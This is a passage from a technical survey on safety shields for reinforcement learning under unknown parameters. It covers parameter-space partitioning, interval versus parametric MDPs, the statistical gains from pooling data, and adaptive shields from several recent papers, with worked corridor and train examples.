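The loop splits only undecided boxes, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The undecided boxes lie along the boundary, which has one dimension fewer than the parameter space, so it is a curve for two parameters and a surface for three. Ten slices per axis give 100 boxes for two parameters and a million for six. A boundary that runs straight across the space passes through about 10 of the 100 boxes and about 100,000 of the million.

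Junges and colleagues state that systems with many parameters are beyond their methods. Heck and colleagues did verify the NRP model with 100 parameters in a single box after merging steps, but every parameter value in that region met the specification, so no boundary crossed it. A table of decisions, by contrast, is useful because some values do not meet the specification.

The growth is less severe if many parameters hardly affect the result. Heck and colleagues verified a model of a power-management controller with two continuous parameters and 16 that could only be 0 or 1. Their loop needed 128 boxes and 0.62 seconds, while checking all 65,536 combinations of the discrete parameters separately took almost 700 seconds. The loop can also cut a box along only some of its axes at a time. Heck and colleagues cut along four, which splits a box with eight parameters into 16 pieces instead of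 the 256 that come from halving every axis.

### From boxes to a shield table

So far, each box has stored a verdict on a single specification, but a shield needs a verdict on every action in every state. Solving the lifted game gives upper bounds on the risks of all these actions at once, and solving its cooperative version gives lower bounds. These two solves are enough for a box to store a whole shield, which labels each action in each state "allow", "block" or "undecided".

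The difficulty is that each pair of a state and an action has its own boundary. In the corridor, the decision on "short" changes at 0.299, and the decision on the edge's only action changes at 0.092. If the software applies five cuts to each of them and combines the results, the table looks like this:

| Range of p | "Short" in s | "Long" in s | Only action in e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0625 | allow | allow | allow |
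| 0.0625 to 0.09375 | allow | allow | undecided |
| 0.09375 to 0.28125 | allow | allow | block |
| 0.28125 to 0.3125 | undecided | allow | block |
| 0.3125 to 1 | block | allow | block |

The complete shield is settled for 93.75% of the values, less than for either action alone. In a larger model this share can fall to zero. Suppose 1,000 state–action pairs have one boundary each, spread evenly over the range. Each of 32 equal boxes then contains about 31 boundaries, so no box has a completely settled shield, although 97% of all entries are settled. It is better to store the undecided entries in the table as undecided than to keep cutting boxes until one has none left.

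The table can also become large. A model with 10,000 state–action pairs and 1,024 boxes needs about 10 million entries, or 2.5 megabytes at two bits per entry. With a million boxes, it needs 2.5 gigabytes. Jansen and colleagues found that computing a single shield for all states at once takes a lot of memory, so they construct it piece by piece.

Storing the upper and lower bounds instead of the verdicts takes more space, but keeps the threshold adjustable. The boxes would still be split to suit the old threshold. If λ rises to 0.2, the decision on "short" changes at about 0.433, inside the wide box from 0.375 to 0.5. That whole box becomes undecided, and the coverage for this action drops from 97% to 87.5%.

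A policy tree is the closest existing thing to such a table. *Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2024) studies large finite families of similar MDPs. One example is a robot that carries coffee across a slippery room, with one MDP for each possible position of a chair. The algorithm solves a game like the lifted one, except that in every state nature picks a member of the family instead of a corner of a box. If the robot has a policy that meets the specification whatever nature picks, the algorithm stores that policy in a leaf of the tree. If no member has a policy that meets the specification, it marks the leaf as empty. Otherwise it splits the family and tries again.

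In one benchmark from Andriushchenko and colleagues, 246 policies cover 94 million MDPs. The algorithm found these policies in less than 30 minutes, while solving the MDPs one at a time covered only 3.7% of them in 24 hours. The researchers give two reasons why a few policies can be enough. Similar MDPs often have similar good policies, and a policy only has to meet the threshold, not be optimal. Both reasons apply to shields as well. But the robot can go straight to the right leaf because it scans the room when it enters and then knows which MDP it is in, whereas a learner with an uncertain slip probability may not know which box is the right one.

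### If the learner's region spans several boxes

A learner uses its data to compute a confidence region, a set of parameter values that contains the true value with a stated probability. If this region lies inside one box, the learner can use that box's shield. The bounds hold for every value in the box, so they hold for the true value if the region contains it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar result for shields computed directly on a learned set of models. The drawback of using the table is that the box may be much larger than the region, and the shield then guards against values that the data have ruled out.

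If the region overlaps several boxes, the shield must allow only the actions that all of them allow. This is not sufficient for safety, because each box may rely on a different policy to keep the agent safe afterwards. This happens at the junction if p lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and λ is 0.5. The table has one box on either side of p = 0.5, and both allow the robot to enter. Once it has entered, there is no action that both boxes allow.

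The partition alone does not reveal this problem. Van de Glind and colleagues note that when a partition has to be right about each parameter value, it makes no difference whether one asks for a policy that suits some value in a region or for one that suits all of them. For a shield, it does make a difference. If the region overlaps the boxes B₁, …, Bₘ, the shield should allow action a in state x only if a single policy σ satisfies

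$$\max_i \max_{u \in B_i} \sum_y P_u(x,a,y)\, r_u^{\sigma}(y) \le \lambda,$$

where r_u^σ(y) is the risk from y under σ at the parameter values u. The same σ must also back all the other actions that the shield allows, so that the agent can always fall back on it.

Finding such a policy can be hard. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that deciding whether one memoryless policy works for every MDP in a given list is NP-complete, although finding a separate policy for each MDP takes only polynomial time. In practice, a learner has three options that need less computation, but each can miss a suitable policy.

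One option for a region that spans several boxes is to go back up the tree of cuts to the smallest box that contains the whole region. The loop has already solved the game for this box, so a single policy for it is available without further computation. But the box may be far too large. In the corridor, a region from 0.24 to 0.26 straddles the second cut, so the smallest box that contains it runs from 0 to 0.5, where "short" is undecided.

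The learner can also test the policy stored with one box on the others. For the same region, the relevant boxes run from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.25 to 0.28125, and both store the policy of going long in s. Under this policy, taking "short" once has a risk of at most 0.072 in the first box and 0.089 in the second, so the shield can allow it. Software could run these tests for neighbouring boxes in advance. Andriushchenko and colleagues shrink their trees in a similar way, by reusing policies found for other parts of the family. At the junction the test correctly fails, and the shield stops the robot from entering.

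Finally, the learner can solve the lifted game for its own region. This gives tighter bounds than the table, but it is a resynthesis.

If no action passes in some state, the shield needs its fallback. A fallback that allows the actions closest in risk to the safest one can't work from a table of verdicts, which contains no risks to compare. This is another reason to store the bounds. Allowing every action that at least one box allows would be a poor substitute, because an action approved for small p may be the most dangerous one for large p. Adding permissions can also make a safe shield unsafe, and in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* Heck and colleagues construct shields for which any added permission does so.

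### If the region touches an undecided box

The cautious response is to block undecided actions. This does little harm in the corridor, since the robot can still take the long route. In other models it may block every route to the goal, or prevent the agent from collecting the data that would settle the question. Brorholt and colleagues also consider an optimistic shield, which assumes the best model that the data allow instead of the worst. It would allow every undecided action in the table, because the lower bound on each action's risk is within the threshold. This may help exploration, but it gives up the guarantee.

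Alternatively, the loop can continue in that one place. Suppose the learner's region runs from 0.26 to 0.29. "Short" is acceptable for every value in this region, but the region overlaps the undecided box from 0.28125 to 0.3125. Splitting this box at 0.296875 is enough to show that "short" is acceptable in the overlap, because the risk in the box's left half is at most 0.099.

Further cuts do not help if the region contains the boundary. For the earlier region from 0.2 to 0.35, the shield has to block "short" no matter how fine the table is, and only more data can change the decision. The learner can often recognise this case before it starts cutting by solving the ordinary model at a corner of its region. If the lowest risk of the action there is above λ, the learner should block the action and leave the table as it is.

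A learner can refine the partition on demand, starting with a few large boxes and splitting only those that its confidence region touches, so it doesn't have to compute the whole table in advance. As the region shrinks, the boxes around the true value become smaller, while the rest of the parameter space stays coarse. The learner then runs the lifted solves during learning, but it can reuse each new entry whenever its region returns to the same box.

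## How do interval models relate to parametric ones?

A learner that solves a lifted game for each new confidence region does almost the same work as one that has no shared parameters and recomputes its shield from an interval MDP. An interval MDP gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound instead of a value. After the agent has picked action a in state x, nature may pick any probabilities for the next states that respect the bounds and add up to one. Write D(x,a) for the set of these distributions. The lowest risk that the agent can guarantee then satisfies

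$$W(x) = \min_a \max_{\mu \in D(x,a)} \sum_y \mu(y)\,W(y),$$

where W is 1 in unsafe states and the smallest solution counts. Robust value iteration finds W by applying this equation repeatedly, and differs from ordinary value iteration only in the inner maximum.

### The worst distribution in one state

Suppose an action can take a robot to the goal, to an edge or straight into a fall. In the current round of value iteration, these successors have risks of 0, 0.5 and 1. Nature finds the worst distribution in three steps:

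1. Order the successors from the highest current risk to the lowest.
2. Give each successor its lower bound.
3. Hand out the remaining probability in that order, filling each successor up to its upper bound before moving on to the next.

In this example the lower bounds add up to 0.62, so 0.38 remains:

| Successor | Current risk | Bounds | Lower bound | Share of the remaining 0.38 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
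| fallen | 1 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| edge | 0.5 | 0.10 to 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| goal | 0 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The worst-case risk of the action is 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.30. No other choice of probabilities gives a higher risk, because any change would move probability from a more dangerous successor to a less dangerous one. The edge's probability stays below its upper bound of 0.45 because the goal's probability must be at least 0.50.

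The computation stays fast with thousands of unknown transitions because nature chooses probabilities separately for each state–action pair. With 10,000 unknown transitions spread over 5,000 pairs, each round sorts 5,000 very short lists, and adding another unknown transition lengthens only one of them. Heck and colleagues note that verifying an interval chain takes polynomial time, whereas verifying a region of a parametric chain is much harder in general.

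### A parameter for every state–action pair

An interval MDP is a parametric MDP in which no two state–action pairs share a parameter. A pair with two successors needs one parameter, which lies between two bounds. A pair with more successors can have one parameter for each of them, where each parameter lies within its own bounds and they all add up to one.

Conversely, a parametric MDP together with a region describes a set of ordinary MDPs. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, call such a set an uncertain MDP. It is an interval MDP only if the transition probabilities of each state-action pair can vary freely within fixed bounds, independently of the other pairs. Shared parameters usually prevent this, because the probabilities in one state then restrict those in others.

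Replacing a parametric model with intervals discards these restrictions, much as lifting does. For the robot on the shelf, whose true risk is p(1 − p), intervals give the same loose bound as lifting.

The two methods can differ slightly when a state has three or more successors. Suppose an action leads to A and B with probability p/2 each and to C with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The risks at A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0.2. Lifting keeps A and B equally likely, so the highest risk is 0.38, at p = 0.6. The interval model only requires A and B to each have a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. It therefore allows 0.3 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.6 for C, which raises the bound to 0.42. The original form of lifting preserves dependencies within a state and loses only those between states.

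A learner that applies parameter lifting to its current confidence region solves a game of about the same size as the interval MDP, using the same kind of iteration. The parameters can tighten the bounds, but only work done in advance avoids resynthesizing the shield.

Parametric interval chains are mixed models in which the interval bounds are themselves parameters. They suggest another way to compute a shield once. The learner could fix its estimate and leave the half-width of the intervals as the unknown. In the corridor, suppose the estimate of p is 0.2 and the bounds are 0.2 − η and 0.2 + η. The shield allows "short" as long as the upper bound is at most 0.299, which means η is at most 0.099. The learner could then update the shield as its uncertainty shrinks without solving the model again, but only while the estimate stays the same, and new data usually change both the estimate and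 the half-width.

### What shared parameters gain from data

The strongest argument for parameters in a learning problem is probably statistical. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple confidence interval for a probability. After n trials, the true value differs from the observed frequency by more than

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at most δ.

Fifty separate corridors like the running example have 100 slippery state–action pairs, one at s and one at e in each corridor. Each pair has two outcomes, and the robot has visited each pair 50 times. All the intervals must be correct at once with 95% confidence, so a learner that estimates every pair separately has to divide the allowed error of 0.05 among 100 intervals. With δ = 0.0005 and n = 50, the half-width of each interval is about 0.29.

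If all the slips are known to have the same probability p, the learner can pool the counts. It then estimates a single interval from 5,000 trials and can use the whole error probability of 0.05 for it. The half-width is about 0.019, which is 15 times narrower than without pooling. A factor of 10 comes from having 100 times as much data, and a factor of 1.5 from no longer dividing the error probability among intervals. To get equally narrow intervals without pooling, the robot would have to visit each pair more than 11,000 times.

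This difference changes which actions the shield allows. Suppose all observed frequencies are exactly 0.2. With separate intervals, p could be as high as 0.49, so the shield blocks "short" in all fifty corridors. It allows "short" in all of them with the pooled interval, because p is then at most 0.22. Under the same assumption, separate estimates would need about 420 visits per pair before the shield allowed "short", whereas the pooled estimate needs about 190 visits in total, or two per pair.

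Hoeffding's inequality gives wider intervals than necessary for simple counts. Brorholt and colleagues, who use it in one of their estimators, note that it needs more data. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact probabilities of the possible counts. For 10 slips in 50 visits, it runs from 0.05 to 0.45, while Hoeffding's upper end is 0.49. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) work on improving such estimates for statistical model checking, which analyses a model from samples when its probabilities are unknown. In the fifty corridors, the narrower interval still leaves "short" blocked, so a better formula helps much less here than pooling.

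A learner that recomputes its shield repeatedly also needs the intervals to be correct at every update. Dividing the allowed error probability among 20 updates as well increases the half-widths to about 0.34 for separate estimates and 0.026 for the pooled one. The pooled interval is still narrow enough for the shield to allow "short".

### Different expressions with the same parameter

Pooling works only if the transitions have exactly the same probability. Suppose the probability of slipping is p on a bare ledge and p/2 on a ledge with a rubber mat. The learner can't pool the counts from the two ledges, even though both provide information about p.

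Schnitzer and colleagues combine interval and parametric models by translating each interval into a constraint on the parameters. If the data put p between 0.15 and 0.50 and p/2 between 0.05 and 0.20, the second interval means that p lies between 0.10 and 0.40. Together, the constraints put p between 0.15 and 0.40. This also narrows the interval for p/2, the slip probability on the ledge with the mat, to between 0.075 and 0.20. If a third ledge has slip probability 0.8p, the learner can bound it between 0.12 and 0.32 before the robot steps on it.

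One of their benchmarks, in which a controller sends commands to a Mars rover over unreliable satellite channels, shows how few unknowns a large model may have. The largest version has 1.7 million states and 9.6 million transitions, but only six parameters and 1,543 distinct expressions. At their confidence level of 99.9%, dividing the allowed error among the expressions instead of the transitions would make Hoeffding intervals only about a fifth narrower, so most of the benefit has to come from pooling and combining the data.

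With several parameters, the resulting confidence region is generally not a box. Finding the best policy for it is NP-hard in general if nature has to use the same parameter values everywhere. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore give nature more freedom in one of three ways. The guarantee survives because the true values remain among nature's choices. Two of the three ways lead to an ordinary interval MDP, and all of them use linear programs, which optimize a linear expression under linear constraints:

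| What nature may choose for each state–action pair | Preparation | Work per pair in each round |
|---|---|---|
| any parameter values in the region | none | one linear program |
| any distribution within the range that each expression has over the region | two linear programs per expression | sorting successors |
| any distribution within the range that each expression has over the smallest box around the region | two linear programs per parameter | sorting successors |

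The bounds become looser from the top row to the bottom. The choice in the top row is the same as in lifting, except that the region does not have to be a box.

The box can lose most of the information in the data. Suppose the rover has only been in places where the probability of successful communication is the average of two channel reliabilities, and the data put this average between 0.45 and 0.55. Either reliability could still be anything from 0 to 1, as long as the other compensates. The smallest box around the region is then the whole parameter space, and over this box the average ranges from 0 to 1. This is a problem for a precomputed table, because the true region may cross many of its boxes.

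Schnitzer and colleagues report substantially tighter results from combining different expressions than from a baseline that already pools identical ones. The parameters do not let them avoid recomputation, however. In their online experiments, they rebuild the uncertain model and compute a new exploration policy whenever the number of visits to some state–action pair has doubled.

### If the sharing assumption is false

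All these gains depend on the transitions sharing parameters. Suppose one of the fifty corridors is wet, with a slip probability of 0.6 instead of 0.2 in both of its slippery states. The pooled frequency is then about 0.208, and the interval runs from 0.189 to 0.227. Using the upper end, the shield calculates a risk of 0.06 for "short" and allows it everywhere. But the true risk in the wet corridor is 0.37, far above the threshold of 0.1. Collecting more data in the same proportions makes the problem worse, because the interval shrinks around a value that is wrong for this corridor.

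Separate estimates would have kept the robot off the wet ledge, but also off the 49 ledges where "short" is acceptable.

A wrong assumption about the model's structure is sometimes detectable from the data. If no parameter values satisfy all the constraints, the confidence region is empty. This happens with probability at most δ when the model is correct, so Schnitzer and colleagues treat an empty region as evidence against the assumed structure and fall back on the original intervals.

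This check can't find the wet corridor if the learner has already pooled the counts, as their method does for identical expressions. Pooling leaves a single interval for p, which always contains the pooled frequency, so the region is never empty. The learner would have to test for differences before pooling, for example by comparing each pair's interval with the interval from all the other pairs combined. If it divides the error among these 200 intervals, the interval for a wet ledge starts at about 0.30, and the one for the others ends at about 0.23. These intervals don't overlap, which shows that the ledge is different.

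However, a corridor with a slip probability of 0.4 would probably pass this test after 50 visits per pair, even though its risk of 0.17 is too high for the shield to allow "short". Passing the test is therefore not enough to justify pooling, and the designer also needs a physical reason to believe the probabilities are equal.

The reason only has to support approximate equality. If every slip probability lies within 0.03 of some common value, none can exceed their average by more than 0.06. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for averages of trials with different probabilities, so with an observed frequency of 0.2, every slip probability is at most 0.2 + 0.019 + 0.06, or about 0.28. This bound is low enough to allow "short", but it would be too high if the probabilities could lie up to 0.05 from the common value.

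### Parameters that change between runs

Pooling data over time assumes that a parameter stays the same. For a drone in changing wind, the average wind over a hundred days may be a poor estimate of today's wind. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, model such changes by drawing new parameter values from an unknown distribution for every environment. A policy then comes with a performance level and a bound on the probability that its performance falls below that level in a new environment.

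The method samples many environments and learns a policy on half of them. For each environment in the other half, it collects runs, learns an interval MDP from them and computes the policy's worst-case performance in that model. The lowest of these results becomes the guaranteed performance level.

In the drone benchmark, the guaranteed probability of reaching the target without a collision was 0.710, against a true worst case of 0.711 among the sampled environments. With 300 test environments and 99% overall confidence, at most 2.7% of new environments should fall below the guaranteed probability, and about 0.3% did. The bound would have been about 1.5% at the same confidence if the 300 environments had been known exactly instead of learned from data.

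The guarantee covers a single fixed policy from its initial states. It could therefore certify a shielded agent after training, but not an agent whose policy is still changing.

### A shield for a learned interval model

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues build a shield directly on learned intervals. They first sample every state–action pair in a simulator and compute Clopper–Pearson intervals. Robust value iteration then gives each state an upper bound β on the lowest risk the agent can guarantee there. The agent starts learning only after this, under a shield that no longer changes.

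The bound β is valid if it equals 1 in unsafe states and applying the equation for W once more doesn't raise it in any state, even if β isn't the exact solution. This condition is easy to check, and it rules out the underestimates that ordinary value iteration can produce.

The shield limits the risk of a whole run by giving the agent a budget. At the start, the budget is the highest acceptable risk. Whenever the agent picks an action, it also assigns a new budget v(y) to every possible next state y. This new budget must be at least β(y), which is 1 in unsafe states. If the current budget is b, the shield allows action a in state x with these assignments if

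$$\max_{\mu \in D(x,a)} \sum_y \mu(y)\,v(y) \le b.$$

The agent may also randomize between several actions and assignments if their average meets this limit.

The robot in the earlier example can take a 0.1 risk of disaster in each of four states. With a budget of 0.1, taking the first risk requires 0.1 × 1 + 0.9v ≤ 0.1, so v, the probability of disaster if the robot survives that risk, must be zero. The first risk therefore uses up the whole budget, and the robot must avoid all further risk. If we only know from data that each risk is between 0.08 and 0.12, the shield forbids even the first one, because 0.12 exceeds the budget.

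Every policy that this shield allows keeps the risk within the limit for all probabilities in the intervals. If β is exact, the shield also allows every policy that does so. It can allow them all because the agent decides how to divide the budget, so the shield doesn't have to fix one division for all policies.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues test the method with a known and an unknown transition graph. When the graph is unknown, the learner needs extra samples to rule out transitions it hasn't seen, which it can do only because they assume a minimum transition probability. With 1,000 states, four actions, 95% overall confidence and a minimum probability of 0.01, even an action that always leads to the same state must be sampled about 1,900 times before the learner can rule out any other successor.

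The experiments use two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state–action pair and an overall confidence of 95%. They compare the robust shields with a shield that has the true probabilities and one that treats the observed frequencies as exact. The frequency-based shield often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples it frequently missed the required safety level. The robust shields met that level wherever they could be built, but with few samples some intervals were so wide that no policy satisfied the limit, as in a slippery version of Pacman. With more samples, the robust shields' rewards came close to those under the shield with the true probabilities.

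The measured safety rates are only a rough check. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, and even 45 episodes without a violation would be compatible with a violation probability of about 6%. The main evidence for the robust shields is therefore the proof.

This design avoids resynthesis by gathering all the data first, an approach Brorholt and colleagues reject for agents that can't practise in a simulator. It also estimates every state–action pair separately. The proof requires only that the true probabilities lie within the intervals, so the same shield would work with pooled data. In the fifty corridors, pooling would reduce the sampling from about 420 visits per pair to two, provided none of the corridors is wet.

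## Which existing shields already take unknown quantities as inputs?

Several existing systems do most of their safety analysis in advance and adapt the shield to an unknown quantity while the agent runs. This quantity may be a train's braking power, the position of obstacles or the friction of a floor. None of the systems described below takes the transition probabilities of a parametric MDP as input, but each solves part of that problem.

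### One proof for all bounds

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a person writes the shield as a formula with symbols for bounds on the unknown quantities. A theorem prover (software that checks mathematical proofs) confirms that the shield is safe. New data tighten the bounds while the agent runs, and the proof remains valid.

One example from Feng and colleagues is a train that must stop before a given point. The controller commands an acceleration u, where u = −B means full braking. The actual acceleration is θu + φ, with θ and φ unknown. Worn brakes could make θ small, for instance, and a downhill slope could make φ positive. The shield has a lower bound θ̲ and an upper bound θ̄ on θ, and an upper bound φ̄ on φ. Full braking therefore slows the train at a rate of at least b = θ̲B − φ̄, and a command u ≥ 0 accelerates it by at most a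 = θ̄u + φ̄. If the train has speed v and distance d left, and the next command comes after at most T seconds, the shield allows u if

$$vT + \frac{aT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b} \le d.$$

The first two terms are the furthest the train can travel before the next command, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. For a partial brake, a small θ is the worst case, so the formula for a would need θ̲. The printed version uses θ̄ throughout, which would overestimate the brake's effect.

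Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s with 420 m left, B is 1 m/s² and T is one second. The agent wants to accelerate with u = 0.5:

| θ̲ | θ̄ | φ̄ | b | a | Distance needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 453 m | block |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 270 m | allow |

The proof treats the bounds as symbols and assumes only that they are correct. It relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no allowed action can break. Here the invariant is that b is positive and v²/(2b) ≤ d, so the train can still stop in time. The proof has four parts:

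1. The invariant implies safety, because d can't be negative if it is at least v²/(2b).
2. Every allowed command preserves the invariant. For acceleration, this is what the shield's test checks. Under full braking, the stopping distance shrinks by at least one metre for every metre travelled.
3. The shield always allows some action, because full braking is available whenever the invariant holds.
4. Tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one, because they can only increase b.

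None of these steps uses a particular value for θ̲, θ̄ or φ̄, so one proof covers all bounds. After new data arrive, the shield only has to evaluate the formula with the new numbers, as it would with a solution function. But a person has to find the formula rather than get it by solving a model, and the formula may be more cautious than necessary.

For the four case studies, the tool generated 32 statements to prove. The prover handled 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour. Writing the model and the invariant also takes expertise.

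### Getting the bounds from data

The unknown can also be a whole function. In another train example, the slope of the track adds an unknown acceleration f(x) at position x, which changes by at most k per metre. A measurement ωᵢ at position xᵢ, with random noise ηᵢ, then gives a bound for every other position:

$$f(x) \le \omega_i + k\,|x-x_i| + \eta_i.$$

The noise in each measurement is unknown, so the shield adds a safety margin. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², and the bound may fail with probability 10⁻⁸, a single measurement needs a margin of 0.56 m/s². Averaging 100 measurements reduces the margin to 0.056 m/s², but some of them come from further away, which makes the term with k larger.

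A learned component decides which measurements to average and how much of a safety budget to assign to each new bound. The budget is the total allowed probability that any bound is wrong. The component must choose the measurements without seeing their values, as it could otherwise keep only the favourable ones. For a similar reason, it can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. Once it has used up the budget, the bounds stop improving, but the shield remains valid. Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run is safe with probability at least one minus the budget, provided the real system matches the model.

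They compare their shield with one whose bounds never change, and with an agent that has no shield:

| Case study | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed bounds | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a fixed hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varying tracks, irregular slopes | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on varying tracks, regular slopes | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
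| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash during or after training. The adaptive shield recovered most of the return lost under fixed bounds, and shielding added at most 15% to training time. In the bridge example, the robot never learned to cross with fixed bounds, but with the adaptive shield it learned to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

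The budget was 10⁻⁷ per episode in all but the first case study. A few thousand episodes without a crash can't confirm such a small probability, so the evidence for it comes from the proof.

Randomness enters this framework only through the measurements. The train follows differential equations and never passes the stopping point as long as the bounds are correct. The statements to prove therefore contain no probabilities, whereas shielding an MDP requires assessing risk even when all transition probabilities are known exactly.

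### When the specification varies

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses "parametric" in a different sense. Its model of the robot is fixed, but the set of states the robot must avoid is left unspecified. The robot drives through unknown territory and sees obstacles only when it gets close. The shield must keep it away from every obstacle in view, even as its motion varies within known limits.

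The visible area is a square of 20 × 20 cells on the coarsest grid, and each cell may or may not contain an obstacle. Computing a shield for every arrangement would mean solving 2⁴⁰⁰ problems. Corsi and colleagues instead compute one shield per cell, each of which avoids an obstacle in that cell alone. When the robot sees several obstacles, the software combines the relevant shields in two steps:

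1. In every state, keep only the actions that all the relevant shields allow.
2. Remove states that have no action left, then remove every action that could lead to a removed state, and repeat until nothing changes.

The second step is necessary because the relevant shields may have no allowed action in common, as at the junction. Corsi and colleagues prove that the two steps exclude no safe behaviour. Each precomputed shield allows every action that safety permits, so any controller that avoids all the obstacles uses only actions that remain after the first step. The implementation replaces the continuous states with a grid, so there the result holds only relative to the grid.

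The robot's view moves with it, so the next shield may have to handle obstacles that aren't yet visible. The current shield therefore treats everything outside the visible area as an obstacle. As the robot moves, some of this space turns out to be free, and the new shield always has a safe action.

Computing the shields in advance took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. Corsi and colleagues compared the combination step with computing a new shield from scratch on 70 random navigation problems. Combining was almost always faster, and up to five times faster on the finest grid. The combination step repeats the same kind of computation as ordinary synthesis, but on a model with the known unsafe actions already removed, so it needs fewer rounds and each round takes less computation.

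Updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, while one time step in the robot's model lasts 0.1 seconds, so a real robot would probably have to slow down or wait. In some simulations the robot stayed safe but got stuck and could not reach its goal.

The same two steps aren't sound for combining the shields of several parameter boxes when actions carry risks. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the learner's region overlaps two boxes. In state w, "left" has a risk of 0 in box 1 and 1 in box 2, "right" has the opposite risks, and "middle" has a risk of 0.4 in both. Another action, "jump", fails with probability 0.3 and otherwise leads to w. Within each box, the risk of "jump" is 0.3, because the robot can then pick the safe side. Both shields allow "jump" and "middle", so every state still has an allowed action. But a robot that jumps and then has only "middle" left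 faces a risk of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, which is above λ. The method works for Corsi and colleagues because each of their actions is either safe or unsafe.

### Hidden physical parameters

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) treats gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia in robot simulations as unknowns. These values change between episodes, and the agent can't observe them.

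Before the agent starts learning, Kwon and colleagues train a fixed set of neural networks g₁, …, gₖ on 1,000 recorded episodes. A weighted sum of the networks predicts the state that follows action a in state s:

$$\hat s = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s,a).$$

While the robot moves, the software uses least squares to fit the weights bᵢ to the robot's observed transitions. The weights serve as learned parameters, so when friction changes, the software recalculates these few numbers and leaves the networks unchanged.

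If the robot is far enough from every hazard, the shield does nothing. Otherwise it draws several candidate actions from the agent's policy and predicts the next state for each. It subtracts an allowance for prediction errors from each predicted safety margin and picks one of the actions with the largest positive results. If no result is positive, it takes the action with the highest result. The shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead, because prediction errors accumulate.

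Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the allowance from past errors. For example, with 99 past errors and a failure probability of 2%, it uses the 98th smallest error. The next error has at least a 98% probability of staying below this value, provided it arises in the same way as the earlier ones. An adaptive version adjusts the allowance as conditions change.

The resulting guarantee is much weaker than a limit on the risk of ever reaching an unsafe state. Kwon and colleagues prove that, if the predictions stay within the allowance with probability 1 − δ, the long-run share of steps with a safety violation is at most

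$$\delta + \bar\varepsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where ε̄ is zero if the shield finds a safe action at every step. Even then, δ = 0.02 permits 20 violations in 1,000 steps. The theorem says only that some suitable ε̄ between 0 and 1 exists. Since ε̄ = 1 makes the bound 100%, it is informative only if there is a separate reason to think that safe actions are nearly always available.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Kwon and colleagues tested two robots on four tasks each, with more obstacles and more extreme physical values than in training. Their method combined few violations with good returns, while most of the six other algorithms sacrificed one for the other, even though they received the true hidden values. Part of the improvement came from a change to the training objective that discourages risky actions, but the shield alone also reduced violations. Episodes took 5%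 to 45% longer than with the underlying learning algorithm alone, and the shield ran its full check in 7% to 29% of steps.

### Families computed in advance

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control theory, computes a reachable set, which here means the states from which a system can no longer avoid danger. For a train with speed v, braking rate b and distance d to the hazard, these are the states with d < v²/(2b). The usual analysis fixes b and must be rerun if b changes. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) instead computes a family of these sets, indexed by properties of the system and its environment. When one of these properties changes, the system looks up the corresponding set. In simulations, this kept the system safe as conditions changed.

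One can obtain such a family by treating b as an extra state variable that never changes. This is simple but can require much more computation. With 100 grid points each for distance and speed, the analysis covers 10,000 points, and adding 100 grid points for b raises that to a million. A lookup also requires a value for b. If the learner knows only an interval for b, it can use the lower end here, because weaker brakes are always worse. If neither end of an interval is always worse, the learner faces the same difficulty as one whose region spans several boxes.

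For MDPs, the closest counterpart is the policy tree of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which covers a finite family of MDPs. But each policy in the tree fixes every action, while a shield has to leave the agent a choice. A finite family also can't cover a continuous parameter. A tree for the corridor with p = 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99 would give no guarantee at p = 0.205.

Feng and colleagues describe earlier work for agents that don't know which member of a model family they face. That work starts with a finite set of plausible models and discards those that the observations contradict. Their own method extends this idea to continuous unknowns and noisy measurements.

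### Repairing the specification instead

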